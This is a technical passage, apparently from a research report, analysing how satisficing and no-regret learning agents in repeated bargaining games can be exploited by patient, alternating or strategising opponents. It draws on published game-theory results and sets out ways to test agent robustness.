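A designer can raise the probability as high as they like by moving λ closer to 1, but the values used in the simulations give a fairly weak guarantee. A 95 per cent guarantee requires λ of about 0.997. The true probability may be well above the bound, and narrowly missing zero does little harm. With only two choices, the window never closes and the agent is certain to learn to defect. The larger drawback is time, and Stimpson and Goodrich assume a long game and agents that care about the future.

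They then argue informally that a clever opponent can't do much better than a constant defector. If the opponent cooperates at first and defects later, the agent becomes dissatisfied, lowers its threshold and eventually learns to defect too. But they concede that a coalition of clever agents could manipulate a satisficing agent.

A single clever opponent may be enough. Suppose that, in the same example with λ = 0.99, the agent's threshold has already fallen to 0.2. The opponent contributes 4 units whenever the agent is choosing at random. If the agent contributes all 10, it gets 0.25, which satisfies it, and the opponent keeps contributing 4. If the agent contributes less, the opponent contributes nothing in the next round, so the agent gets 0 or less and goes back to choosing at random. The agent needs 11 random choices on average, or about 22 rounds, before it contributes 10, and its threshold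 barely moves in that time. After that, the agent gets 0.25 a round and the opponent gets 1.15, compared with 1 each under full cooperation.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only opponents who never contribute. The agent stays above its security level of 0, but it gets a quarter of what it would under full cooperation. Other opponents might alternate between treating the agent well and treating it badly to raise and lower its threshold.

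### Which thresholds win a larger share

Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applied the 1998 rule to a small bargaining game over 4 units. The proposer can offer an even split of 2 each, which the responder always accepts, or ask for 3 and leave the responder 1. The responder can accept or refuse the uneven split. If it refuses, both get 0.

Napel proved that when trembles are rare and λ is close to 1, the players almost always reach a deal. But either the even split or the uneven one can dominate in the long run, depending on how the thresholds tremble. Satisficing therefore helps the players avoid wasting the surplus, but it doesn't guarantee either of them a fair share.

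In the baseline simulation, λ was 0.8 and each threshold trembled about once every 20 rounds. Over 20 million rounds, the players split evenly about 62 per cent of the time and unevenly about 37 per cent, with refusals in the remaining 1.5 per cent. The proposer averaged roughly 2.34 units a round and the responder 1.60.

Napel then varied the parameters and found that players with a higher λ got more on average. Suppose the proposer's threshold starts at 2.8 and the responder's at 1.8, so that no deal satisfies both, and every round ends in refusal. If λ is 0.8 for both, the proposer's threshold falls below 2 after two rounds, while the responder's is still above 1. The proposer is then willing to settle for the even split. But if only the proposer's λ is raised to 0.95, its threshold stays above 2 for six rounds. The responder's falls below 1 after three, so the responder becomes willing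 to accept the uneven split first.

Players also did better if they were more likely to repeat an action after a large disappointment, or if their thresholds trembled more often or by larger amounts. An upward tremble leads a player to challenge a poor deal, while the other side usually doesn't notice a downward tremble during a good deal. This suggests designing agents whose thresholds occasionally shift upward but never downward.

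Stubbornness helps only up to a point. When both players were more likely to repeat an action after a large disappointment, refusals became more common and their combined payoff fell. Both players in these simulations were simple satisficers, and neither tried to work out the other's rule. Napel suggests testing machine players against people and says people might discover the "inherent exploitability" of satisficing. A high λ makes the agent slower to give way, but it doesn't stop a patient opponent from wearing the threshold down.

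### When payoffs are noisy

Even small measurement errors disrupt the 2003 algorithm. Suppose two players are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but each reads its payoff of 3 as 2.9 or 3.1 with equal probability. Their thresholds settle near 3, so about half of the readings fall below them, and after each low reading the player chooses its next move at random. Cooperation therefore keeps breaking down, even though the actual payoff for cooperating is still 3.

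Accepting payoffs up to 0.2 below the threshold α is a simple fix, but an opponent in the divide-10 game could exploit it by always offering exactly 0.2 less than the current α. The agent would accept every time, and α would fall by 0.2(1 − λ) a round. With λ = 0.99, that is 2 units over 1,000 rounds.

The learning rule in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* handles noise more gradually. The agent keeps a probability x for each action. After playing an action, it raises that action's probability by ε(1 − x)φ, where ε is a small step size. If the payoff meets the threshold, φ equals the payoff. Otherwise, φ equals the payoff minus a multiple of the shortfall, but never falls below a small positive number.

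For example, let x = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and α = 3, with a multiple of 5 and a minimum φ of 0.1. A payoff of 3 raises x to 0.65, and a noisy reading of 2.9 still raises it to 0.62, but a payoff of 2 raises it only to 0.505. The agent reacts strongly to a real drop in its payoff but only slightly to a small error. The threshold also moves more slowly than the probabilities, for instance with a step of ε² = 0.01 (λ = 0.99).

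*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) proves that, in *weakly acyclic* games, such agents spend almost all their time at pure Nash equilibria in the long run if all payoffs are positive and the noise and step size are small enough. A pure Nash equilibrium is a one-shot equilibrium in which every player picks a definite action instead of choosing at random. A game is weakly acyclic if players can reach such an equilibrium from any starting point by improving their own payoffs one player at a time. Earlier aspiration-based methods could handle noise only if the agents coordinated periods of exploration, which this rule doesn't need.

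This is useful for engineering, but it changes what the agent learns. The only pure Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. If a designer adds 1 to every payoff to make them all positive, the theorem predicts that these agents will mostly defect, whereas the 2003 agents usually learned to cooperate. For games with several equilibria, Chasparis shows how to derive conditions under which the agents reach an efficient one. But an efficient bargain can still be unfair, as in the divide-10 game.

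The theorem also assumes that every player uses this learning rule and that the errors are small. If an adversary offers 1 unit every round, the agent observes those offers correctly, so filtering out noise doesn't protect it.

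## Testing the agent against an opponent who waits

The simplest way to exploit a satisficing agent is to make the same low offer every round until the agent accepts. The opponent doesn't have to lie about what is possible. The agent earns 0 each time it refuses, and each 0 lowers its threshold until the low offer is good enough. The opponent gives up only the income it would have earned while waiting. The figures that follow are calculated from the threshold rule and the discount factor, not taken from a published experiment.

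### How long the agent holds out

If the divide-10 agent starts with a threshold of 5 and its opponent offers 2 every round, the threshold after n refusals is 5λⁿ. The agent accepts once this is 2 or less, which takes ln(2.5)/ln(1/λ) refusals, rounded up. With λ = 0.9, the threshold is 2.15 after eight refusals and 1.94 after nine, so the agent accepts in the tenth round. Payoffs of 2 then pull the threshold back up towards 2 but never above it, so the agent keeps accepting.

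After waiting n rounds, the opponent gets 8 a round, compared with 5 a round from an even split at the start. With a discount factor of δ per round, the opponent does better by waiting if 8δⁿ is more than 5. If the game has a fixed number of rounds N and the opponent doesn't discount, it does better by waiting if 8(N − n) is more than 5N.

| λ | Refusals before the agent accepts 2 | Lowest δ at which waiting pays | Shortest fixed-length game in which it pays |
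|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.949 | 25 rounds |
| 0.99 | 92 | 0.9949 | 246 rounds |
| 0.999 | 916 | 0.9995 | 2,443 rounds |

A higher λ makes the exploit less rewarding, but for any λ below 1, an opponent who is patient enough will still find it worth waiting.

An opponent's patience per round depends on how often rounds happen. A firm that discounts money at 5 per cent a year and negotiates once a day has a δ of about 0.99986. It would gain by waiting out all 916 refusals, which takes two and a half years. If two programs negotiate every minute, the same wait takes about 15 hours and costs the opponent almost nothing in interest. In practice, the chance that the game ends early is probably a bigger deterrent than interest.

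Even when a game is too short for a very low offer to benefit the opponent, a less extreme one can. With λ = 0.99 and 200 rounds, offering 2 earns the opponent 108 × 8 = 864 units, less than the 1,000 from an even split. The agent refuses an offer of 4 only 23 times before accepting, so the opponent earns 177 × 6 = 1,062. An opponent who doesn't discount future earnings can gain from some low offer if the game lasts more than about 1/ln(1/λ) rounds, or about 100 here.

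### The opponent's best offer

Suppose the opponent offers the agent a share s of the total every round, and the agent's threshold starts at half. The agent refuses ln(0.5/s)/ln(1/λ) times before it accepts. Let k = ln(1/δ)/ln(1/λ), which compares how fast the opponent discounts with how fast the threshold falls. The wait reduces the value of the opponent's income by a factor of (2s)ᵏ, so that income is worth as much as a steady share of (1 − s)(2s)ᵏ from the first round.

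This is largest at s = k/(1 + k) when k is at most 1. The opponent's best lasting offer is therefore less than half when k is below 1, and if k is 1 or more, it does best to offer an even split immediately. Since k is below 1 exactly when δ is greater than λ, the opponent gains from some low offer whenever its discount factor is higher than the agent's retention weight, apart from small effects of rounding to whole rounds.

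For example, if λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9975, k is about 0.25. The opponent's best offer is then 20 per cent, and waiting for the agent to accept it is worth about 0.64 of the total per round to the opponent, compared with 0.5 from an even split. If k = 0.1, the best offer falls to 9 per cent and waiting is worth 0.77.

The starting threshold doesn't appear in the formula for the best offer. Against this opponent, a high start mostly wastes time, although research on satisficing agents recommends it. If k = 0.25 and the agent starts at 8 instead of 5, the opponent waits 138 rounds instead of 92 and still offers 2. The extra wait reduces the value of the opponent's income from 0.64 to 0.57, but the agent has to wait too. A high start raises the agent's share if the opponent is impatient. With k = 2, an agent that starts at 8 gets two thirds of the total, which is more than its fair share.

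A tester can run this check on any agent that negotiates repeatedly, without seeing its code. The tester makes a constant low offer, counts the refusals before the agent starts accepting, and compares the discounted result with an even split. Testing several offers is important because an agent that holds out long enough against an offer of 2 may still give in too quickly to an offer of 4.

### When the agent accepts at random

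So far the agent has refused every offer below its threshold. The original algorithm is easier to exploit, because a dissatisfied agent picks its next action at random. With only two actions to choose from, it accepts half the low offers while still dissatisfied.

An opponent who offers 2 now earns 4 a round on average during the wait instead of 0. The wait is longer because the agent's average payoff is 1 instead of 0, so its threshold falls more slowly. The threshold reaches 2 after about ln(4)/ln(1/λ) rounds, or 138 with λ = 0.99. The first time the agent accepts after that, it is satisfied and keeps accepting.

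The next table compares the two versions for λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.998. The last two columns express the value of the opponent's income as a constant number of units per round, and the second of these uses the threshold's average path.

| Offer to the agent | Refusals by the strict agent | Opponent's value, strict agent | Opponent's value, random acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 23 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
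| 3 | 51 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 92 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 161 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Random acceptance helps the opponent most when its offers are lowest. Against the strict agent, offering 1 is slightly worse for the opponent than offering 2, because the wait is so long. Against the random agent, the opponent can be greedier, because even if it offers almost nothing, it earns close to 5 a round, nearly half the total, while it waits for the agent to learn.

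A designer should therefore have the agent refuse every offer below its threshold, as the divide-10 agent does.

### Bully

The agent is working correctly when it gives in. Crandall and Goodrich show that against an opponent who always plays the same action, an agent that starts high and learns slowly will very probably settle on a reply at least as good as its maximin action. If the opponent always offers 2, the best reply is to accept, and an agent that does so has done well if it is judged only by its security level.

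Other learning algorithms have the same weakness. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call an agent that learns its best reply to a fixed opponent a follower, and they designed a strategy named Bully to exploit it. Bully works out the follower's best reply to each action Bully could take, then every round plays the action that earns Bully the most given that reply. In the divide-10 game with whole units, Bully offers 1, and the follower's best reply is to accept because 1 is better than 0. An offer of 0 is riskier because the follower would lose nothing by refusing.

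Littman and Stone tested Bully against Q-learners in games including chicken. In chicken, both players get 3 if they both give way and 1 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. The learners chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged about 3.37, almost exactly what it would earn if the learner always gave way except when it randomly chose not to. The learner would then average about 1.48, close to its security level of 1.5 and about half of the 3 it would get if both gave way.

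Stubbornness isn't always exploitative. In another of their games, where matching the other player's action matters most, Bully kept playing the action that leads to the better of the two matching outcomes. It averaged 2.85, while pairs of learners averaged between 1.4 and 1.9 because they often settled on the worse one. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully defects and both sides do badly. Bully's success depends on the victim's best reply to a tough opponent also being good for that opponent, as it is when dividing 10 units.

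The strategy also depends on the victim adapting. Two Bullies playing chicken never give way and get 1 each, less than either could guarantee itself. Littman and Stone describe a "meta-game" in which two smart players each put off learning for as long as possible, hoping the other will adapt first. A high λ is one way to put off learning.

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) reports something similar in S++, an algorithm that chooses among several leader and follower strategies. In the paper's version of chicken, mutual cooperation paid each player 0.84, while a player who exploited the other's cooperation got 1 and left the other 0.33. S++ spent the first rounds trying to bully its partner. When the partner was another copy of S++, bullying failed and both copies eventually learned to cooperate, but sometimes only after more than 50 rounds. They could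 do so because S++, unlike Bully, can change its approach when the other side doesn't give in.

### Patient players with short-lived partners

Economists have studied patient, stubborn players mainly through the theory of reputation. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) study a long-run player whose partners each care about only one round but know what happened in earlier rounds. They define the *Stackelberg strategy* as the fixed action to which the long-run player would most like to commit, and they assume at least a small chance that the player really is committed to it. In any Nash equilibrium, the player then gets at least a minimum payoff that approaches what full commitment would earn as its δ approaches 1.

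For example, suppose both sides name a demand at the same moment, and both get 0 if the demands add up to more than 10. The long-run player can demand 9 or 5, and each new partner can demand 5 or 1. The Stackelberg strategy is to demand 9, because the partner's best reply is to demand 1. At first, partners think there is a 1 per cent chance that the long-run player always demands 9.

A partner who asks for 1 is certain to get it. Asking for 5 makes sense only if there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the player will demand 5 this time. If the player demands 9, the next partner's estimate that the player is committed rises by a factor of at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. Starting from 1 per cent, the estimate passes 80 per cent after at most 20 of these conflicts, however long the game lasts, and every partner after that asks for 1.

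The result is weaker when one side moves first, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. For example, if nobody ever offers a responder less than 5, an observer can't tell whether it would refuse a lower offer.

Levine and Fudenberg's partners are rational, and they give in because they come to believe that resistance is hopeless. The satisficing agent gives in without forming any belief about the opponent. It would give in even with proof that the opponent was bluffing, because its threshold rule doesn't use that information. Unlike a short-lived partner, the agent plays in every round and could gain later by holding out now, but the rule doesn't include that gain either. An opponent can therefore treat this single long-lived player much like a series of short-lived partners.

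### When both sides may be obstinate

A long-lived victim can build a reputation too. The standard model comes from *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), in which two players divide a single total and both lose from delay. Each player is probably rational but has a small chance of being obstinate, always demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. Rational players then have a reason to imitate obstinate ones. The model applies fairly directly to the divide-10 game if a deal lasts for all later rounds.

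*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes what happens once both players have made their demands. Each either waits or concedes, and in equilibrium each concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between the two. Suppose the players are dividing 10, the opponent demands 8, the agent demands 5, and both discount at 1 per cent a round. The opponent can have 5 now, so it loses 0.05 by waiting a round, and it gains an extra 3 if the agent concedes. The agent therefore has to concede at a rate of 0.05/3, or about 1.7 per cent a round. The agent can have only 2 now, so it loses 0.02 by waiting a round, and by the same reasoning the opponent concedes at about 0.7 per cent a round.

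The longer a player goes without conceding, the more likely it looks to be obstinate, and this reputation grows faster if a rational player in its position would concede faster. If each side starts with a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, the agent's reputation would reach certainty after about 276 rounds and the opponent's after about 691. But in equilibrium both must reach certainty at the same time, because a rational player would concede as soon as it was sure that the other side never would. The opponent therefore concedes immediately with a probability of about 94 per cent, and if it doesn't, its reputation rises enough for both to reach certainty together.

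When both sides are equally patient, the greedier one usually concedes first. To win with a demand of 8, the opponent would need a discount rate below 0.4 times the agent's. When obstinate types become very rare on both sides and players can choose from a wide range of demands, the delay disappears and each player's share depends only on relative patience. The agent gets r(opponent)/(r(agent) + r(opponent)) of the total, where r is a player's discount rate, so two equally patient players get half each.

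The opponent's best lasting offer to the satisficing agent, k/(1 + k), follows the same formula, with ln(1/λ) in place of the agent's discount rate. If the rational agent's discount rate is four times the opponent's, it gets 20 per cent, as does the satisficing agent at k = 0.25. The retention weight therefore works like the agent's patience. An agent with λ = 0.9 settles as if a deal lost a tenth of its value every round, even if its owner is happy to wait for years. At the same share, the satisficing agent is also worse off than the rational one, because it settles only after all the refusals.

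### When the agent can't build a reputation

Equal patience protects the agent only if the opponent believes the agent might never give in. An opponent who has read the agent's code knows that it will give in. For this case, Fanning and Wolitzky describe an earlier result by Myerson (1991), in which only one player might be obstinate. If both players are patient, that player gets almost its full demand, even if delay hurts it more than the other player.

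A rational player keeps refusing only if it expects the other side to relent soon. Each time the other side doesn't, it looks more likely to be obstinate, so the rational player gives in by some final date. Shortly before that date, the rational player would hold out only if the other side was very likely to relent in the little time left. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment. But the other side can't be very likely to relent at many moments in a row, because its total chance of relenting can't exceed the chance that it was bluffing. If offers are frequent, the final date must therefore come almost immediately.

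The satisficing agent does better than this in one respect, because it makes the opponent wait, which deters anyone with a δ below λ. This advantage suggests that a designer shouldn't simply replace the threshold with a best-reply calculation, since a rational agent with no reputation for firmness might give in at once.

The players' reputations can also differ. In a variant by Kambe (1999), which Fanning and Wolitzky also cover, each player has a known probability z of becoming stuck with its opening demand. Equally patient players then receive shares inversely proportional to their values of ln(1/z). If the opponent's z is 10 per cent and the agent's is 0.1 per cent, the opponent gets 7.5 units and the agent gets 2.5. If the opponent's z stays fixed, the agent's share approaches 0 as its own z does.

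These predictions rely on each side reasoning correctly about the other's strategy. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a later model that assumes only that each player's strategy makes sense given some belief about the other. If z is the chance that a player is committed, the player can guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln z) against a rational opponent by announcing a demand that rises over time to compensate for any delay. For z = 1 per cent, that share is about 18 per cent, which is substantial for such a small chance of commitment but far below a full Stackelberg payoff.

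Repeated games between two long-lived players are even harder to predict. Wolitzky (2011) studied players who can sign binding contracts about future play and who might be obstinate in ways that aren't immediately distinguishable. By adding new obstinate types without changing the total probability of obstinacy, he could make almost any efficient division an equilibrium, as long as it gave both players at least what they could guarantee themselves. Waiting makes sense if players who act tough for a long time and then accept anything are more common than truly obstinate ones. A satisficing agent is rather like the players who eventually give in, so an opponent who recognizes it has good reason to wait.

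### Outside options and deadlines

An outside option can make a reputation for toughness useless. Fanning and Wolitzky present an argument by Compte and Jehiel (2002) about players who prefer leaving to accepting an obstinate opponent's offer, but prefer an ordinary deal to leaving. If one player convinced the other that it was obstinate, the other would leave. So neither has any reason to pretend to be obstinate, and they immediately agree on the deal they would have made if both were known to be rational.

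An outside option also helps the satisficing agent, though less, because it guarantees a minimum payoff but not a fair share of what is left. With the outside buyer from the earlier example, each refusal pays the agent 3, so its threshold after n refusals is 3 + 2λⁿ, which always stays above 3. The agent will therefore never accept an offer of 2, however long the opponent waits. But if λ is 0.99, an opponent who offers 3.5 only has to wait 138 rounds for the agent to accept, and then keeps 6.5.

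Deadlines can also reduce the advantage of patience. In a model by Fanning (2016), the players must agree before a deadline whose exact date is uncertain. If obstinate players are very rare and stick to constant demands, both sides can get roughly their Nash bargaining payoff however impatient they are. The standoff lasts until close to the deadline, when further delay would greatly reduce everyone's expected payoff. This result assumes rational players. A deadline after 1,000 rounds doesn't help a satisficing agent that accepts an offer of 2 after 92 rounds. A designer who knows roughly how long the game will last can choose λ accordingly.

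Fixing the threshold at 5 would make waiting useless, but it would also rule out deals with honest opponents who regard 4 as fair. The agent could still make some of those deals by accepting lower offers with a probability low enough to make such offers unprofitable for the opponent.

### Obstinate bargaining in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model. Two bargainers chose their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, they entered a second stage in continuous time, where each could only wait or concede to the other's demand. In some treatments, subjects didn't know whether they faced another person or a computer that always stuck to a particular demand. In a control treatment, they always faced another person.

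Subjects made the computer's demand more often when their partner might have been a computer. The theory predicts this, because a tough demand is more believable when some bargainers really can't back down. Embrey and colleagues also found that some subjects conceded at the outset, asking only for what the computer's demand would leave them.

The theory's quantitative predictions were less accurate. Subjects made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflict longer than it predicted, while many others asked for an equal split instead of copying the computer. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful where the source of obstinate behaviour is well established, as it was in the experiment, where the researchers supplied it. A person negotiating with an unfamiliar program might find it harder to judge whether it could back down, and it's unclear whether imitation would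 be as common.

Fanning and Wolitzky also report experiments that added outside options to this design. Subjects copied the computer's aggressive demands less, in line with Compte and Jehiel's argument. But they used the outside options too often, so the bargaining was no more efficient overall.

An experiment by Fanning and Kloosterman (2019) is closer to the divide-10 game, because one subject made all the offers and could keep making them indefinitely. Fanning and Wolitzky report that the outcomes were close to immediate agreement on an equal division, although proposers in one-shot ultimatum games usually keep noticeably more than half. The result is encouraging for fairness-based bargaining. A proposer who can make another offer after a refusal can't treat a low first offer as final, and the responder may be someone who will never accept less than half. But an opponent who knows a satisficing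 agent's rule has no doubt about whether the agent will accept less than half.

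## Testing the agent against an opponent who alternates good and bad treatment

An opponent who makes the same low offer every round only lowers the agent's threshold. If the opponent sometimes raises the threshold instead, it can make a safe action the agent has already found look inadequate, then punish the agent while it searches for something better. Crandall and Goodrich call this *pumping* and show that it can hold a satisficing agent below its security level.

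### A game with a safe payoff of 2

In the first example, the agent chooses A or B while the opponent chooses a or b. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the opponent's payoff is always the negative of the agent's.

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 4 | −9 |
| Agent plays B | 3 | 2 |

B is the safe action because it gives the agent at least 2 whatever the opponent does. The agent repeats any action that meets its threshold and otherwise chooses at random, so once its threshold has fallen to 2 or less, it keeps playing B after trying it once. The opponent then plays a, which gives the agent 3 a round and raises its threshold. Once the threshold passes 2, the opponent switches to b. B now gives the agent 2, which is below its threshold, so it starts choosing at random again and gets −9 when it tries A.

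This is one possible cycle with λ = 0.9:

| Round | Threshold at the start | Moves (agent, opponent) | Agent's payoff | Agent's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | B, b | 2 | searches |
| 2 | 2.045 | A, b | −9 | searches |
| 3 to 9 | 0.94, rising | B, a | 3 each time | repeats B |
| 10 | 2.015 | B, b | 2 | searches |

The agent earns 14 units in the first nine rounds, or about 1.56 a round. Playing B every round would have guaranteed it 18. It does worse in some cycles, because right after receiving −9 it chooses at random and may pick A again.

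Crandall and Goodrich gave their exploiter full information, including the agent's threshold and next move. In this game, the opponent hardly needs to know the next move, since it can play b whenever the agent is searching. They found that the agent's average payoff approached 2 as λ approached 1. For the schedule above, the update rule gives a long-run average of about 1.15 with λ = 0.9, 1.87 with λ = 0.99, and 1.99 with λ = 0.999.

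### Why slower updating reduces the loss

A payoff of −9 is 11 units below the safe payoff of 2, and a payoff of 3 is one unit above it. If the agent weighted all its payoffs equally, the opponent would have to give it 3 eleven times to make up for each −9. Those twelve payoffs average exactly 2, so the opponent would gain nothing. With λ = 0.9, the agent gives less weight to the −9 as newer payoffs arrive, so the opponent has to give it 3 only seven or eight times and profits from the difference.

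Each round moves the threshold by (1 − λ) times the difference between the payoff and the threshold. If the threshold ends a cycle where it began, these moves sum to zero, so the agent's average payoff over the cycle equals its average threshold. In this game, the threshold drops below 2 after each −9, and the opponent inflicts another −9 soon after the threshold recovers. Both averages therefore stay below 2 for any λ below 1. The first −9 lowers the threshold by about 11(1 − λ), which is 1.1 units with λ = 0.9 but only 0.011 with λ = 0.999.

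### When the agent settles on the wrong action

Crandall and Goodrich's second game gives the agent a third action, and a small dip in the threshold can now do permanent harm. These are again the agent's payoffs:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | −9 | 4 |
| Agent plays B | 3 | 2 |
| Agent plays C | 1.8 | 1 |

B still guarantees the agent 2. But if the threshold falls to 1.8 and the agent tries C while the opponent plays a, its payoff of 1.8 meets the threshold. The opponent can then stop alternating and play a forever, and the agent will keep playing C. It gets 0.2 less per round than its security level and never learns that B would now yield 3.

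A higher λ makes this less likely. With λ = 0.99, a threshold of 2 falls below 1.8 after two payoffs of −9 in a row, and a searching agent picks A twice in a row one time in nine. With λ = 0.999, it takes 19 such payoffs in a row. Payoffs from C also lower the threshold, so it can fall below 1.8 in other ways, but by a rough calculation this happens in only a few searches per million. An opponent who can repeat the cycle indefinitely will still succeed eventually, which is why Crandall and Goodrich went on to design a provably secure variant.

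Crandall and Goodrich also tested whether an ordinary learner could find an exploit without full information. They used WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning that uses only its own actions and payoffs. Over 100,000 rounds of the second game, it learned to hold the agent's average payoff below 2 when λ was 0.99 by mixing its two actions, which kept the agent from settling. The slower agent, with λ = 0.999, avoided exploitation and averaged more than 2. Crandall and Goodrich caution that WoLF-PHC might have exploited this agent too with different learning parameters, so a tester should vary the opponent's settings as well as the agent's.

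Pumping works only if the agent must act before it knows what it will be paid. The divide-10 agent sees each offer before it responds, and its threshold stays above its security level even with the outside buyer from earlier. The agent becomes vulnerable again if it accepts a price before it knows the quality of what it is buying. A supplier could then deliver good work until the agent expects it, and deliver poor work when the agent tries a new type of contract.

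### Whether no-regret learners are safer

Many standard learning algorithms guarantee *no regret*, which rules out pumping. This means that, over a long game, the learner's average payoff falls at most slightly below what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. In both games above, playing B every round would have earned at least 2 a round, so a no-regret learner must average nearly 2 or more.

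The guarantee doesn't stop an opponent from steering the learner, though. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an "optimiser" that plans its moves around the learner's algorithm. The paper compares the optimiser's earnings with the *Stackelberg value*, the most it could get per round by committing publicly to a fixed strategy, possibly a random mixture, and letting the other side choose its best reply.

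Their example uses a *mean-based* learner, which nearly always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. Popular no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights work this way. Each cell shows the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.1 replaces a number that Deng and colleagues let shrink towards 0.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
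|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

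Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. During the first half, Left's total rises to 50 while Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0, so the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns nothing. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round, so its lead is gone after 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, because Middle only catches up in the last round. The optimiser earns 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds, or 900 in total. As Left's gain of 0.1 a round under Top shrinks towards 0, this total approaches 1,000.

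The learner earns 0 overall, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret. Yet it would have earned 1 by playing Middle in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. *Swap regret* counts this kind of mistake. It compares each action the learner played with the alternatives, using only the rounds in which the learner played that action.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't earn appreciably more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner with no swap regret. Across the rounds in which such a learner plays Right, that action must be close to a best reply to the optimiser's average behaviour. The optimiser could have committed to that average behaviour from the start, so it gains nothing from switching. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner that has only two actions or plays a game in which the two sides' payoffs always add up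 to the same total.

These are long-run results for simple games. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the optimiser's payoff can take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value. It also notes that games with private information or several moves per round need stronger conditions than no swap regret, and real negotiations often have both. The protection can also fail for a group of learners. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each want to match the optimiser's action, and the optimiser wants them to choose different actions. Both learners use a standard algorithm with no swap regret, but the optimiser can still manipulate them jointly by alternating between its two actions. A company that runs several agents against one opponent would have to test them together.

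For a bargaining agent, the larger problem is that the Stackelberg value may be very unfair. In the earlier version of the divide-10 game with simultaneous demands, the opponent's best commitment is to demand 9, so its Stackelberg value is 9. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, an optimising opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. A no-regret agent can therefore end up with about 1 unit a round. Having no swap regret only prevents the opponent from getting more than 9.

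An agent can't rely on its opponent finding it too hard to plan, either. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal sequence of moves against a mean-based learner, even if the opponent knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. But this is a worst-case result about games that grow larger as play gets longer. In a small game, an opponent can find a profitable plan by hand, as the 1,000-round example shows, and a plan doesn't have to be optimal to hurt the agent.

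### Misreporting payoffs to one's own agent

An opponent that also uses a learning agent, instead of choosing its moves directly, can manipulate the other side by giving its own agent false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who each enter their payoffs into a no-regret agent and leave the agents to play each other. A user can sometimes gain by entering false payoffs, because its agent then pursues a goal other than the user's own and the other side's agent adapts to the resulting moves.

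In the simplest example, the first user's agent plays Top or Bottom and the second user's agent plays Left or Right. Top gives the first user 1 against Left and 3 against Right. Bottom gives 2 and 4, so it is always better by 1. If the first user reports these payoffs truthfully, their agent learns to play Bottom, the other agent learns to reply with Left, and the first user gets 2.

Suppose the first user instead tells its agent that Top yields 5 against Left. On average, its agent now plays Top half the time. This makes Right more attractive to the other agent, which plays it three quarters of the time. At the true payoffs, the first user gets an average of 2.5 from Top and 3.5 from Bottom, or 3 overall. It can raise this overall average towards 3.5 by exaggerating more. If the second user also misreports in its own best interest, the payoffs approach 3 for the first user and 4 for the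 second, which is better for both than the truthful outcome.

Misreporting can also leave both sides worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents choose how much each firm produces. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully to their agents, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, its agent produces more and the other firm's agent cuts back, which raises the first firm's profit by 12.5 per cent, to 1/32. But when both firms misreport strategically, each declares a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50, which is 28 per cent less than if both had reported truthfully.

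In the divide-10 game, an owner could protect its agent against a waiting opponent by falsely telling it that every refusal is worth 4 units. If the agent's threshold starts at 5, it will never fall below 4, however long the opponent waits. But if both owners tell their agents that a refusal is worth 6, the agents will never agree. A tester should therefore include opponents whose agents run a standard algorithm on false payoffs.

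### Opponents trained to shape the agent's learning

A person has to design a pumping schedule with a particular agent in mind. Researchers have also trained programs to find such strategies, an approach called *opponent shaping*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how the field developed. An early method, LOLA (2018), calculates how its own behaviour will change the opponent's next learning step, so it needs a mathematical model of the opponent. M-FOS (2022) works without one by treating each whole episode as a single move in a larger game and learning by trial and error which moves lead to good results later.

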